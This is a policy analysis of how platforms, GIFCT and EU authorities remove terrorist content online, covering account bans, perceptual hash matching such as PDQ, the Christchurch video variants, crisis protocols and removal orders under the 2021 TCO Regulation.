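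The evidence that removal shrinks the audience is much stronger, and the two effects can occur together because they concern different people. Committed supporters will install another messaging app, but people who are merely curious probably won't, and many subscribers never follow a channel to a new platform. When neo-Nazi groups began leaving Telegram in September 2024, one with more than 13,000 subscribers there had attracted fewer than 1,000 on its new platform, according to ISD's *Neo-Nazi accelerationists seek new digital refuge amid looming Telegram crackdown*. That was an early count, and the group had moved by choice, but it gives some idea of how much of its audience a group can lose by moving.

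A smaller audience does not necessarily mean fewer attacks. In November 2020, a year after the action, a gunman killed four people in Vienna, and Amaq still released a video of him pledging allegiance to the group's leader. Neither the Twitter study nor the Telegram study measured recruitment or violence.

Supporters later rebuilt much of the web infrastructure as well. In June 2024 authorities took down servers in Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Iceland, and Spanish police arrested nine people. The servers had hosted websites, radio stations and a news agency that were linked to Islamic State and published in more than 30 languages, according to Eurojust's *Major takedown of critical online infrastructure to disrupt terrorist communications and propaganda* (2024).

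The threat and the material persisted in 2025 and 2026, but there is little evidence about the size of the audience, so it is unclear whether the loss of audience that began in 2019 has lasted. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries, most of them published in 2025. The security services still ranked jihadist terrorism as the main terrorist threat, and the overall threat was increasingly decentralised and conducted through digital media. The EU IRU's audio action of March 2026 found material on 40 platforms.

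### Acting on accounts instead of items

A Telegram channel works like a mailing list. Only its administrators can post, and subscribers receive whatever they send. If Telegram deletes one video, the administrators can post another a minute later. Deleting the whole channel also removes its old posts and subscriber list, so the next video, even if Telegram has never seen it, has no audience until the administrators build a new one.

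Twitter went further, suspending 299,649 accounts for promoting terrorism in the first half of 2017, three quarters of them before their first tweet. Those accounts had no posts to compare with known propaganda, so Twitter must have relied on other signs. It said its internal anti-spam tools had flagged 95 per cent of the suspended accounts.

Deleting a whole channel, rather than single items, matters for propaganda that exists in many variants. Suppose a supporter posts 100 altered versions of a film to a channel with 5,000 subscribers. If the alterations defeat hash matching, moderators who work item by item may have to assess all 100. But if they recognise one version and delete the channel, they remove every version posted there. The supporter can use software to make another variant in seconds, but needs much longer to regain 5,000 subscribers who know and trust the channel.

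The moderators still have to recognise the account, and they often do so by what it posts. On Twitter, the accounts that linked to official Islamic State propaganda lasted the shortest time. Supporters learned from this, and by April 2017 most had replaced the group's symbols with default profile pictures and used meaningless strings of letters and numbers as names. They diluted the group's branding in a similar way after the Telegram action. Such disguises make an account harder for both moderators and sympathisers to find.

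Accounts that need no followers are a more serious problem. On 3 April 2017 Conway and colleagues found 153 Twitter accounts spreading links to that day's official propaganda, including 50 that supporters had created that evening for the purpose. By midnight on 4 April only 24 per cent of those 50 were still active, but supporters had opened a similar number of new accounts for the next day's material. The researchers thought supporters were probably organising these bursts on another platform, such as Telegram. Deleting the Twitter accounts would not have stopped that organising, and each day's links had several hours to circulate.

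Wrongly deleting an account also does more damage than wrongly deleting a single video, because the owner loses everything they have posted and all of their contacts. Telegram evidently mistook the volunteers for supporters because they had joined the same groups. Criezis proposed that Telegram delete any channel a user could find with a simple keyword search, to cut off potential recruits, and leave selected private groups open so that people could keep monitoring them. Telegram would then be knowingly hosting terrorist propaganda so that its readers could be watched.

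## Platforms' voluntary cooperation and the shared hash database

When Telegram deletes a channel, copies of its videos on other platforms stay online. Since 2017, some of the largest platforms have exchanged hashes of the terrorist material they remove to help each other find such copies. No law requires this, and the arrangement grew partly out of meetings between companies and European governments.

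### From the EU Internet Forum to GIFCT

The European Commission launched the EU Internet Forum in December 2015, five months after the EU IRU started work. The Forum brings ministries, police and civil society groups together with internet companies, which at first included Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter. It cannot make rules, but ministers use its meetings to press for voluntary measures, and companies present what they have done.

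On 5 December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes for the most extreme terrorist images and videos they had removed. The announcement came three days before the Forum's second ministerial meeting, which suggests that the Forum had some influence, although national governments were pressing the same companies separately. The four companies founded GIFCT in June 2017.

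Meta managed the database until GIFCT took over in 2022. Five of the 14 companies that could use it in 2021 had never joined GIFCT or shown that they met its conditions (GIFCT, 2022), and they lost their access.

To join, a company must publish rules that explicitly prohibit terrorist or violent extremist activity, and must be able to handle users' reports and appeals. It must also regularly publish figures on what it removes and commit to the UN's principles on business and human rights. The other two conditions, an interest in new technical tools and support for civil society groups that challenge extremism, are looser. Members don't have to use the database, and those that want to must first sign a separate information-sharing agreement.

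GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) lists 39 members at the end of 2025. Seven had joined that year, including TikTok, Snap, Roblox and the AI developer Anthropic. X, a founding member as Twitter, left to concentrate on its own safety work. Only members can use the shared hashes, so X can no longer check uploads against them, and GIFCT cannot make it return.

### What companies share

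A company that finds terrorist content on its service computes a hash of it, labels the hash and adds it to the database. The company does not share the picture or video, or any information about the user who posted it.

At first the database covered only images and videos from organisations on a UN sanctions list. After the Christchurch attack in 2019, GIFCT added footage that attackers film of their own violence, and it has since added attackers' manifestos and extremist groups' branded publications. The criteria still exclude bystanders' footage of an attack. GIFCT has kept them narrower than many members' own rules so that each entry is useful to as many companies as possible.

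About 92 per cent of the hashes in the database carry a label for the type of behaviour involved. Roughly three quarters of these labels are for glorifying terrorist acts, 16 per cent for graphic violence, 6 per cent for recruitment and instruction, and 2 per cent for imminent threats. Because glorification is hard to define, a large part of the database depends on how someone interpreted a picture or video.

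Each member company chooses which hashes to use and what to do when an upload matches one, so adding a hash to the database does not by itself remove anything from another company's platform. In the procedure that GIFCT describes, a company that finds a match sends the upload to a moderator, who confirms the match and applies that company's own policies. A company could also block matches automatically, but it would then rely entirely on the judgement of the company that added the hash.

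### Why an ordinary hash is not enough

The simplest way to recognise a file is by its cryptographic hash, which changes completely when anything in the file changes. MD5, for example, turns a file of any size into 128 bits, usually written as 32 characters. The MD5 hash of the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins 9e107d9d. Adding a full stop changes the whole hash, which then begins e4d909c2.

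Cryptographic hashes are very reliable for finding exact copies, and they are quick to compute and compare. But platforms often compress videos when users upload them. Someone who downloads a compressed video and posts it elsewhere is sharing a different file, even if no viewer could see the difference, so its MD5 hash will not match the original's. GIFCT's database therefore contains perceptual hashes as well as cryptographic ones (Thorley, 2023, *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*).

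PDQ is a perceptual hash for images that Facebook developed and released as free software in 2019. According to Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), its designers drew on an older method called pHash. PDQ turns a picture into 256 bits in four steps:

1. The software discards the colours and shrinks the picture to a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values.
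2. It applies a discrete cosine transform, a standard calculation that describes the grid as a sum of wave patterns. Some patterns are broad shifts between light and dark, and others are fine stripes. The result is a number for the strength of each pattern.
3. It keeps the numbers for 256 of the broadest patterns (16 by 16) and drops the rest.
4. It finds the median of those 256 numbers, then writes a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

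Compression and resizing mostly affect fine detail, which PDQ discards, so they hardly change the hash. The software also calculates a quality score, because an almost uniform picture, such as a black screen, has too few features for a useful hash.

The software compares two hashes by counting the positions at which their bits differ, a number called the Hamming distance. Identical hashes have a distance of 0, while the hashes of two unrelated pictures should differ in about 128 of the 256 positions. A company has to decide how large a distance still counts as a match. PDQ's designers considered a distance of 30 or less a good sign of a match, according to *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019).

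### A toy example with 16 bits

Suppose that a hash had only 16 bits, and that a company compared a known propaganda picture with a compressed copy:

- Known picture: 1011 0010 1100 1010
- Compressed copy: 1011 0010 1100 0110

The hashes differ only in the 13th and 14th positions, so the Hamming distance is 2. If the company accepts distances of up to 2, it finds the copy. Now suppose that users upload three more pictures:

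| Upload | Hash | Distance from the known picture |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | 1011 0010 1100 0110 | 2 |
| Harmless picture with a similar layout | 1011 0100 1100 1001 | 4 |
| Copy with a large caption | 0111 0001 1100 0110 | 6 |
| Unrelated picture | 1101 0010 0011 1001 | 8 |

No threshold lets the company catch both copies without also flagging the harmless picture. At a threshold of 2, the company misses the captioned copy. At 4, it still misses that copy and now flags the harmless picture. At 6, it catches both copies but still flags the harmless picture, and at 8 it flags everything in the table.

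A 256-bit hash separates copies from unrelated pictures by a much wider margin. If the hash bits of unrelated pictures were like independent coin tosses, the distances between their hashes would cluster around 128 with a standard deviation of 8. A distance of 30 would be about 12 standard deviations below the average, which would almost never happen by chance.

Real pictures are less random than coin tosses. Many show a face against a plain background or a dark shape under a bright sky, so unrelated pictures can share the same broad patterns of light and dark. *MONET* (2026), which describes a collection of images for training image generators, used a 64-bit hash to look for duplicates. When it grouped pictures whose hashes differed by only a few bits, most groups were real copies, but unrelated pictures were sometimes only one bit apart. These errors became more common when it allowed larger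 differences. PDQ's hash is four times as long, so it should confuse fewer pictures, but it also relies on broad patterns.

A stricter threshold misses more altered copies. *ReuScope* (2026) tested 50 medical images with two 64-bit hashes, both of which had to be within the threshold. When the threshold fell from 6 to 2, compressed copies still matched in 148 of 150 cases, but matches for one mild change to the picture's geometry fell from 40 out of 50 to 5. The sample is small and has nothing to do with propaganda, so the exact figures won't carry over to GIFCT's database. But the test shows that a company can tighten its threshold, see little change in matches for compressed files, and still lose most matches for copies altered in another way.

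Large databases push companies towards strict thresholds, because a platform compares every upload with every entry. For a service with millions of files, *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) recommends at most one false match in ten million comparisons. GIFCT's database holds about 329,000 distinct images, so at that rate about 3 per cent of harmless pictures would match at least one of them. A platform that received ten million pictures a day would have some 330,000 false matches daily, so it would need a far lower error rate.

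### How well matching works

Perceptual hashes work best on the changes that ordinary file sharing makes to images. Dalins and colleagues, who worked with the Australian Federal Police, tested PDQ on 225,887 images from child abuse investigations. After they converted the images to other file formats, 99.96 per cent were still within the threshold of 30, and almost 95 per cent had an identical hash. PDQ also handled moderate shrinking and small amounts of added text well. It did much worse when an edit covered a large part of the picture or changed its framing.

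Dalins and colleagues note that PDQ's designers intended it for images that people had altered "non-adversarially", meaning without trying to avoid detection. Supporters of a terrorist group often do try to avoid detection, and Saltman and Gilmour (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence*, their policy brief for GIFCT, that some already use generative tools to alter known material for this purpose.

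Newer methods use neural networks trained to recognise copies. Kazempourradi and colleagues compared 21 image methods, old and new, on a wide range of edits. With the threshold set for one false match in ten million comparisons, the best method found 75.5 per cent of the altered images. Its training data could not be used commercially, which may rule it out for many companies. The best method with a permissive licence found 65 per cent.

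These percentages depend on which edits the researchers chose, some of which were severe. A platform would catch more copies if most of its re-uploads were only compressed. But when the edits were varied, the best available method missed about a quarter of the copies.

Video needs further steps because the software has to compare thousands of frames. Facebook's first public method, TMK+PDQF, samples 15 frames per second and describes each one with a variant of PDQ. It averages these descriptions into a summary of about one kilobyte. The software compares two videos more closely only if their summaries are similar, using a further 256 kilobytes of data that also reflect how the picture changes over time. In the Australian tests, the method recognised every video whose compression had changed but did less well when editing affected the picture or the timeline.

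Meta later released vPDQ, which computes an ordinary PDQ hash for individual frames. To compare two videos, it measures what share of the frames in one have a close match in the other. This should make excerpts easier to recognise, since a short clip can match part of a longer film even if an average of the whole film looks quite different.

GIFCT matches PDFs by comparing the text inside them. In 2023, Thorley, then its director of technology, described the lack of an equivalent for audio as a gap. GIFCT still counted only images, videos and PDF texts at the end of 2025, and put audio on the agenda for a members' working group in 2026. Audio matching could have been especially useful in the EU IRU's action against speeches and songs in March 2026. Kazempourradi and colleagues describe audio identification as mature, so the technology is not the main obstacle.

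### The size of the databases

GIFCT's database had just over 200,000 hashes in 2019, according to the law and policy site Just Security. The number of hashes has grown about twelvefold since, but the number of distinct items has recently stopped rising. The figures below are approximate, and those for 2024 come from GIFCT (2025).

| Contents | October 2022 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
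| Hashes | 2.1 million | 2.3 million | 2.4 million |
| Distinct images | 280,000 | 330,000 | 329,000 |
| Distinct videos | 90,000 | 78,000 | 79,000 |
| Distinct texts from PDFs | 200 | 200 | 200 |

GIFCT counts files that look identical or nearly identical as one distinct item. Each item has almost six hashes on average, partly because the database contains different versions of the same picture or video and partly because it uses several types of hash. In 2025 the number of hashes rose by about 123,500, while the number of distinct items stayed at roughly 408,000. Members may have added more versions of known material, or removed about as many old items as they added.

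A single event can account for a large share of the database. In June 2022, attackers in the Indian city of Udaipur killed a man and released video of the murder. At the end of 2025, 119,764 hashes, or about 5 per cent of the total, carried the label for this attack. The share was 10 per cent in October 2022, which would be around 216,000 hashes. Members seem to have removed or relabelled nearly half of them since then.

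The number of texts has not grown, although GIFCT planned to begin hashing extremist groups' publications in 2023. Members that check uploads against the database are therefore much better equipped to find a known video than a known magazine.

Tech Against Terrorism, an initiative that the UN's counter-terrorism directorate launched and supports, maintains a separate list of 213,512 hashes from 53,990 archived files. The organisation classifies the files partly by hand and partly with machine learning. The list probably overlaps with GIFCT's, so adding the two totals would overstate how much material companies can recognise.

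Tech Against Terrorism considers the existing databases of terrorist content small compared with those for child abuse images, which often hold millions of hashes. It points out that work on child abuse images has had decades of legal backing and investment. Terrorist groups also publish irregularly, and whether something breaks the rules often depends on context. A small database could therefore mean that companies are missing a lot of terrorist content, or that they add only clear cases.

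### Who checks the entries

Organisations that worry about wrongful removals cannot inspect the contents of GIFCT's database. By 2019 dozens of civil society groups, including the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, had criticised its lack of transparency. GIFCT cannot inspect the original material either, because it stores hashes rather than the files.

If a moderator mistakes a news report for propaganda and adds its hash to the shared database, every member that uses the hash will get a match when someone uploads the report. A company with human reviewers may notice the mistake, but one that blocks matches automatically will repeat it. The error could therefore remove the report from several platforms, and its publisher would have to appeal to each company separately.

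GIFCT's main reply is that members remain responsible for their own decisions. Members can record disagreement with an entry, which others can see before using the hash. In 2022 GIFCT asked several companies to check random samples of the hashes they had added. The companies reported no significant quality problems, although a very small number of entries had the wrong label and even fewer did not belong in the database. But GIFCT did not publish an error rate, and the companies were checking their own work.

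The feedback from other companies is more independent, but there is little of it. By October 2022, 34,014 hashes, or 1.6 per cent of the database, had been assessed by at least two companies, which disagreed about 6 per cent of them, or roughly 2,000. GIFCT rightly warns against applying this percentage to the whole database, because members do not choose entries for comment at random. Some disputes reflect differences between companies' policies. At the end of 2025 only about 2 per cent of hashes had feedback, so nearly all entries still rested on one company's recorded judgement.

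In one mistake that the feedback uncovered, a member had added two hashes of a music video that was neither violent nor graphic. The member reviewed the entries and removed them because someone at another company had noticed the match and questioned it. GIFCT does not report whether any member had removed the video in the meantime.

Some entries are now impossible to verify because companies delete the original files when their retention periods end, partly to comply with privacy law, while the hashes generally stay in the database. Members have withdrawn some of these unverifiable hashes, but if they withdrew all of them, the database could no longer recognise older propaganda that supporters still share.

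The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, keeps stricter control over its hash list of child abuse images. According to its *All-time hash data*, assessors view and grade every image before its hash enters the list, and a separate team then checks their assessments. Terrorist content arguably needs such checks more, because it is harder to judge, as Linden's disputes with the French police showed.

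In 2024, GIFCT invited an outside group, led by researchers from the American terrorism research centre START, to review the criteria for entries and how members used the database. In its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, GIFCT promised to carry out the group's recommendations on transparency and accuracy during 2025. But a review of the criteria cannot establish how many existing entries meet them. To find that out, someone independent would have to compare a random sample of hashes with the original files while companies still have them.

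Privacy is one argument against publishing the hashes. GIFCT maintains that nobody can turn a hash back into the original picture, but Kazempourradi and colleagues cite attacks that reconstructed recognisable images from PDQ hashes. An auditor could instead work under supervision at the companies, which would avoid releasing the database.

GIFCT's annual reports give the number of hashes in the database, but not how many uploads matched them or how many of those uploads members removed. The consultancy BSR recommended in 2021 that GIFCT develop measures of how members use the database. Without such measures, it is impossible to tell how much terrorist content the database helps companies find, or how often it leads them to remove lawful content.

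### Europol's planned database

Governments have no access to GIFCT's database. In February 2026 the European Commission announced that Europol would develop a European one, which national authorities and hosting providers could use to flag, match and remove terrorist and violent extremist content. It would include material that companies had removed under the TCO Regulation. The Commission set no launch date and did not explain who would check the entries or whether any company would have to use them.

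The database's size and contents will depend largely on which decisions lead to an entry. Authorities have sent so few removal orders that a database built only from these would be tiny compared with GIFCT's 408,000 distinct items. Referrals would provide far more material, but would include content that no authority had formally ordered a company to remove.

Including "violent extremist" content raises a similar problem, because EU law does not define the term. Europol and the national authorities would need to agree on criteria, whereas GIFCT's members have so far been able to set their own. Some of the material might be lawful, and companies could find it harder to ignore a match when the entry came from the police.

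The Internet Archive's staff caught the French police's mistakes in 2019 by looking at the pages. If the police had added hashes of the same books and broadcasts to a shared European database, other companies might have blocked copies automatically. To prevent this, Europol could have a second expert check each entry and give companies a way to dispute it. It would also need to tell all participating companies when it withdrew an entry, so that they could restore what they had removed.

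## The Christchurch video: hundreds of variants made by people

On 15 March 2019 a far-right gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. In the next 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the footage. It found more than 800 visibly different versions. Because Facebook published more figures about this video than companies usually do about a single item, it is the best-documented case from before generative AI of hash matching against many variants.

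### From the broadcast to the first removal

Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, gave the fullest account in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (2019). The broadcast lasted 17 minutes and received fewer than 200 views while it was live. None of those viewers reported it. The first report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began, 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook accelerated its review of reports about live videos, because it might still be able to send help, and of reports of suicide in videos that had recently been live. This video was no longer live and had been reported for a different reason, so it didn't get accelerated review.

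The police received their first emergency call at 1:41 p.m. and contacted Facebook at 2:29 p.m., according to a spokeswoman quoted by Good Morning America. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from them, by which time it had about 4,000 views. Since the gunman was already broadcasting when the first emergency call came in, the first user report must have reached Facebook by 2:10 p.m., at least 19 minutes before the police did.

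Facebook's classifiers missed the broadcast as well. Rosen explained that they need many thousands of examples to learn a category, and that such footage is rare. Live streams of shooting games look similar, and if the software flagged thousands of them, reviewers might overlook a real attack. He rejected the idea of delaying all live broadcasts the way television stations sometimes do. Facebook carried millions a day, and a delay would also have held up the user reports that help the company alert emergency services.

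Before Facebook knew about the video, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. Many of the copies that circulated later shared details with that copy, such as the bookmarks toolbar visible in a screen recording. Facebook therefore could not contain the footage, even though it responded to the police within minutes. A legal deadline of one hour from the authorities' notice would have made no difference.

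### One and a half million copies

Sonderby (2019) reported in *Update on New Zealand* that Facebook removed about 1.5 million videos of the attack in the first 24 hours, including more than 1.2 million that it blocked at upload. The other 300,000 or so, about 20 per cent, got past the upload check and stayed online until Facebook found them. The real share that got past was higher, because this calculation leaves out copies that nobody found. Facebook published no view counts for the 300,000, so how many people saw the video is unknown.

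Dividing 1.5 million copies by 800 variants gives an average of about 1,900 copies per variant, so recognising one variant let the software deal with well over a thousand uploads on average. The figure is rough because Facebook found "more than" 800 variants and may have counted them over a longer period than the copies. A few versions probably accounted for most of the uploads.

### How the variants arose

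Rosen described a core group who worked together to keep uploading versions edited to defeat Facebook's detection. Many other variants were a by-product of ordinary copying. People filmed a television or computer screen with a phone, recorded their own screen, or passed on a clip a friend had sent them. News channels broadcast parts of the footage, and websites looking for visitors re-cut it into new formats. Some people who shared the video admired the killer, while others were curious or wanted to condemn the violence.

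Perceptual hashes tolerate compression much better than changes in framing, such as those caused by filming a screen with a phone. Someone who was not trying to avoid detection could therefore make a copy that the software did not recognise. Facebook had less trouble with official Islamic State propaganda. Committed followers shared it, but ordinary users seldom did, and television channels did not rebroadcast it.

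Facebook first hashed the original video so that its software could automatically remove visually similar videos from Facebook and Instagram. When hash matching missed screen recordings and other altered copies, the company added an experimental system that compared soundtracks. A video filmed from a television may look different from the original but still have the same sound.

Facebook also added more than 800 distinct videos to GIFCT's shared database, and sent the other members web addresses and an explanation of how it was enforcing its rules. Sonderby says staff also looked at other social media sites to judge what might reach Facebook next. The database has no audio hashes, so it could not help the other members identify copies by their soundtracks.

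Facebook made all of this easier by banning the footage outright, even in posts meant to raise awareness and news reports that showed only a short segment. Its moderators and software no longer had to distinguish between copies by why they were posted. The ban was wider than the EU's later definition of terrorist content, which exempts journalism, and it must have removed posts by people condemning the attack.

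A Facebook spokesman later told Newstalk ZB that the company was checking uploads against more than 900 unique versions of the video and still found isolated new edits, which it added to its database. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* includes screenshots of Christchurch videos and criticises Facebook's software for failing even when the company knew which video it was looking for.

The alterations can also become more elaborate with time. SPLC, an American civil rights organisation that monitors extremists, found dozens of copies of three attack videos on platforms including X, Facebook, Vimeo and Reddit. Most of the videos posted in the first days were direct copies, some shortened or overlaid with a news-style banner. Years later there were also remixes that put the sounds of an attack into music. Software that compares whole soundtracks may well miss these.

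### GIFCT's procedure for the next attack

In May 2019 governments and technology companies adopted the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. GIFCT's members turned their improvised cooperation after the attack into a standing procedure, the Content Incident Protocol. It applied if the perpetrator or an accomplice had filmed or streamed an ongoing attack, the video showed murder or attempted murder, and it was on a member's platform or certain to reach one. Activating the protocol alerted all members and let them add hashes of the footage to the database.

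GIFCT activated its protocol for the third time after a gunman live-streamed his attack in Buffalo, New York, on 14 May 2022. According to GIFCT's *Debrief on Buffalo, New York CIP Activation* (2022), the protocol was in force from 4:52 p.m. that day until 6:31 p.m. the next. In those 26 hours, members added about 740 visually distinct images and 130 visually distinct videos. The number of distinct videos was less than a sixth of the Christchurch figure, but GIFCT did not publish the number of uploads, so nobody outside the companies can calculate how many copies got through.

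Paul Ash, a New Zealand official who worked on the Christchurch Call, told RNZ (2022) that the footage had not spread the way the Christchurch video had, partly because GIFCT acted quickly. But ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, pointed out that the footage had been online for days even though Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube had access to the shared hashes. Both can be right, since a video can spread much less than an earlier one and still be easy to find.

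The procedure also had gaps in the response to the Buffalo attack. Members could not yet share hashes of the attacker's manifesto as a PDF, or of links to copies on sites outside GIFCT. If a user posted a link on a member's platform to a video stored on one of those sites, the database had no hash to match the link against.

In September 2025, GIFCT replaced the protocol with three types of activation, described in *The Incident Response Framework*. A Perpetrator Content Incident covers material attackers produce themselves, and it opens the hash database as the old protocol did. A Digital Footprint Incident covers attackers who made no recording but had a significant online presence. An Incident Advisory is used when little about an event is clear.

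Activations have become much more frequent. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists 14 for 2025 and 28 for 2026 up to 10 November. Ten of those 28 concerned perpetrators' own content, and five of the ten followed attacks in EU countries (two in Italy and one each in Germany, Croatia and Romania). Between October 2019 and May 2025, GIFCT activated the two older procedures for such content only 11 times. The new category may be somewhat broader, so filmed attacks may not have increased as much as activations.

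The number of distinct items varies widely between attacks. Members added about four after an attack in the German town of Schongau, according to GIFCT's *Perpetrator Content Incident Activated in Response to Violent Extremist Event in Schongau* (2026). They added about 45 after an attack in Trescore Balneario, Italy (GIFCT, 2026), and about 110 after one in San Diego (GIFCT, 2026).

The largest of these figures comes from GIFCT's *Perpetrator Content Incident Activated in Response to Violent Extremist Event in Moscow* (2025), on an attack in the Moscow region. Members added about 6,681 items in under 32 hours, or roughly 3.5 a minute. GIFCT's summary does not separate images from videos, so the total can't be compared directly with the 800 videos from Christchurch. The total may be higher because people altered the footage much more heavily, or because members hashed many stills.

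New versions can also keep appearing after the first rush. By 11:30 a.m. on the day after a shooting in Glendale, Arizona, in May 2020, members had added 153 distinct videos. The total was 198 when GIFCT ended the activation ten hours later, according to its *Update on Glendale, AZ Shooting* (2020).

### The EU's crisis protocol and its successor

The EU institutions were already negotiating the TCO Regulation when the Christchurch attack happened. Albus writes in *Eyes Shut, Fingers Crossed* that the attack reignited the debate about platforms' role in terrorism. The regulation took another two years, but a voluntary arrangement was easier to agree on. Ministers and companies adopted the EU Crisis Protocol through the EU Internet Forum on 7 October 2019. IRIS Merlin's *EU Internet Forum adopts “Crisis Protocol” to prevent viral spread* lists Facebook, Twitter, Google and Microsoft among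 the signatories, along with smaller services such as the text-sharing site JustPaste.it.

The protocol was for extraordinary situations in which national measures were not enough to coordinate a fast response across borders. Police and companies would then exchange web addresses, audiovisual material and metadata in real time, according to the announcement reproduced by the Regional Cooperation Council, an intergovernmental body for south-east Europe. The EU's protocol therefore includes the police, unlike GIFCT's procedure, which connects companies with each other.

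A revision in 2023 simplified the criteria for activation. *The revised EU Crisis Protocol* (2023), from the European Commission, sets out four steps:

1. Someone identifies an incident as a crisis, taking into account how many countries it affects and how likely the content is to go viral.
2. The company concerned alerts the affected member states or Europol, or Europol alerts the company. Member states and Europol also notify other companies and any affected country outside the EU.
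3. Europol sets up a coordination team. National police send referrals in real time and keep a log, while companies report what they have removed.
4. Everyone directly involved assesses the response together and identifies lessons for the next crisis.

There is little public evidence of how well this works. Counter Terror Business reported that Europol practised the protocol with technology companies in a tabletop exercise. But Europol does not mention the protocol in the EU IRU's report on 2023, the year Hamas attacked Israel and national authorities responded with several hundred removal orders. No published figures on a real crisis allow a comparison with Christchurch or Buffalo.

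In February 2026 the European Commission announced that it would turn the protocol into an EU Online Crisis Response Framework. Ministers endorsed it on 4 March, as the European Commission's *10th EU Internet Forum Ministerial Meeting* (2026) records. The framework remains voluntary and puts more emphasis on protecting victims. Police can now send early warning alerts to other members of the Forum, according to the Government of Ireland's *Minister of State Niall Collins attends the EU Internet Forum in Brussels*.

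The Commission's February plan went further than these additions. It would let member states use the framework whenever an attack led to heightened online activity, a lower threshold than the "extraordinary situations" of 2019. The Commission also wanted to anchor the framework in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's general law on online intermediaries, which has its own crisis provisions. Europol would provide a technical platform for coordination, and the Commission would write guidance on footage filmed by bystanders, which GIFCT's database excludes.

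### One recording behind every version

The Christchurch footage was easier to deal with than you would expect from the number of uploads, because every version came from the same 17-minute recording and Facebook had the original. Since Facebook had banned the footage outright, a moderator who came across an unfamiliar version only had to recognise the attack, which is much simpler than deciding whether an unknown speaker is glorifying terrorism.

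New versions also began to appear more slowly. Facebook had found more than 800 within days and later reported just over 900 in total, so its early work remained useful. If the 1.5 million uploads had consisted of 150,000 versions, each would have appeared about ten times on average, and recognising one would have saved little work.

Many of the altered copies kept the original soundtrack, so Facebook could find them by their sound when the picture no longer matched. A newly generated video praising the same attack need not reuse the original picture or sound.

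## The 2021 regulation: binding orders beside voluntary referrals

GIFCT, the EU Crisis Protocol and Europol's referrals all rely on companies choosing to cooperate, and by 2018 the European Commission had concluded that too few did. Its *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2024) gives two reasons why voluntary measures had fallen short: few hosting providers had adopted them, and procedures differed between member states.

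A police force had few options when a company ignored its referral. Member states could already order the removal of terrorist content hosted on their own territory, but FRA notes that they typically did so only during criminal proceedings, with a judge or prosecutor involved. Such orders were little help to a French officer who wanted a Romanian web host to delete a video the same day.

In September 2018 the Commission proposed a regulation covering both referrals and binding orders. A company could still have refused a referral, but it would have had to assess each one as a priority and report its decision, and member states could have penalised it for failing to do so. The European Parliament deleted the article on referrals in April 2019, a week after the Internet Archive published its complaint about the French notices. The final text has no rules on referrals, although a recital, a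 non-binding passage in the preamble, states that they have proved effective and should remain available. Authorities can therefore still use unregulated referrals to get videos removed, instead of issuing orders under the regulation.

### One hour to comply

Article 3 of the TCO Regulation governs removal orders. Before an authority sends a company its first order, it must explain the procedure and deadlines at least 12 hours in advance, except in an emergency. The order goes to a contact point that every hosting provider must set up, and the company has one hour from receipt to comply. If a technical failure or another cause beyond its control prevents this, the one-hour deadline runs from when the obstacle is gone. If the order contains manifest errors or too little information, the deadline runs from when the authority has clarified it. The company must keep what it removes for six months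 so that it can restore the item after a successful challenge and investigators can use it as evidence.

Spain issued the first two orders on 24 April 2023, more than ten months after the regulation began to apply. One concerned a PDF on Telegram that glorified right-wing attacks, and the other a video of Islamic State fighters on the Internet Archive. According to the European Commission, Spain chose orders over referrals partly because the cases were urgent, and both companies removed the content in less than an hour. The Archive had warned against a one-hour limit in 2019, but this order covered a single video, compared with the 550 addresses it had faced earlier.

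Spain also faced more routine difficulties. Neither Telegram nor the Archive had a legal representative in the EU at the time, so Spain had no second national authority to send a copy of the order to. Meta accepted orders only through a web form, and Spanish officials complained that the form did not let them send the advance explanation or copy in the authority of the country where Meta has its European base.

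The deadline leaves companies little time to question an order. The regulation does not require them to judge whether the content is terrorist content, and FRA found that small companies in particular are likely to defer to the authority. FRA recommends letting a company contest an order before removing the content if its doubts are well founded. This would delay removal, which matters far more for rapidly spreading footage of an attack than for a five-year-old magazine. Some of FRA's interviewees also questioned whether all kinds of terrorist content are equally urgent.

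### Who can overturn an order

Under Article 4, an authority that sends an order to a company in another member state must also send a copy to the authority there. That authority may examine, within 72 hours, whether the order seriously or manifestly infringes the regulation or fundamental rights. If the company or the user who posted the content requests a review within 48 hours, the authority must carry one out, again within 72 hours. An order that fails the review loses legal effect, and the company must restore the content at once unless its own terms forbid it.

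Suppose the German police mistake a historian's film clip for propaganda and order a platform in Ireland to delete it. The platform complies within the hour. If the historian takes the full 48 hours to request a review and the Irish authority takes the full 72 to decide, the clip stays offline for five days after she learns of the order. Although that is quick for a legal procedure, it is a long time for a post about current events to be unavailable.

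The company and the user can also go to court under Article 9, but only in the country whose authority issued the order. If the historian lives in Portugal, she has to sue in Germany. When FRA did its research, nobody had brought such a case. FRA points out that suing abroad takes effort and that most posts lose their relevance long before a court could rule. Some users may not even know that an authority ordered the removal, because the company has to give the reasons only if they ask. FRA wants companies to give the reasons automatically.

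FRA found that officials were unsure when to review a cross-border order and what criteria to use. It also saw a risk that they would simply trust the colleagues who had issued the order. The lack of successful challenges is therefore weak evidence that the orders were correct.

### "Specific measures" for exposed companies

A removal order covers specific content at a specific web address, which is one reason to doubt whether the regulation reaches AI services. Article 5 goes beyond single items. If a company has received at least two final removal orders within 12 months, the authority of the country where it has its main establishment can declare it "exposed to terrorist content". The company must then take "specific measures" to protect its service and report on them within three months.

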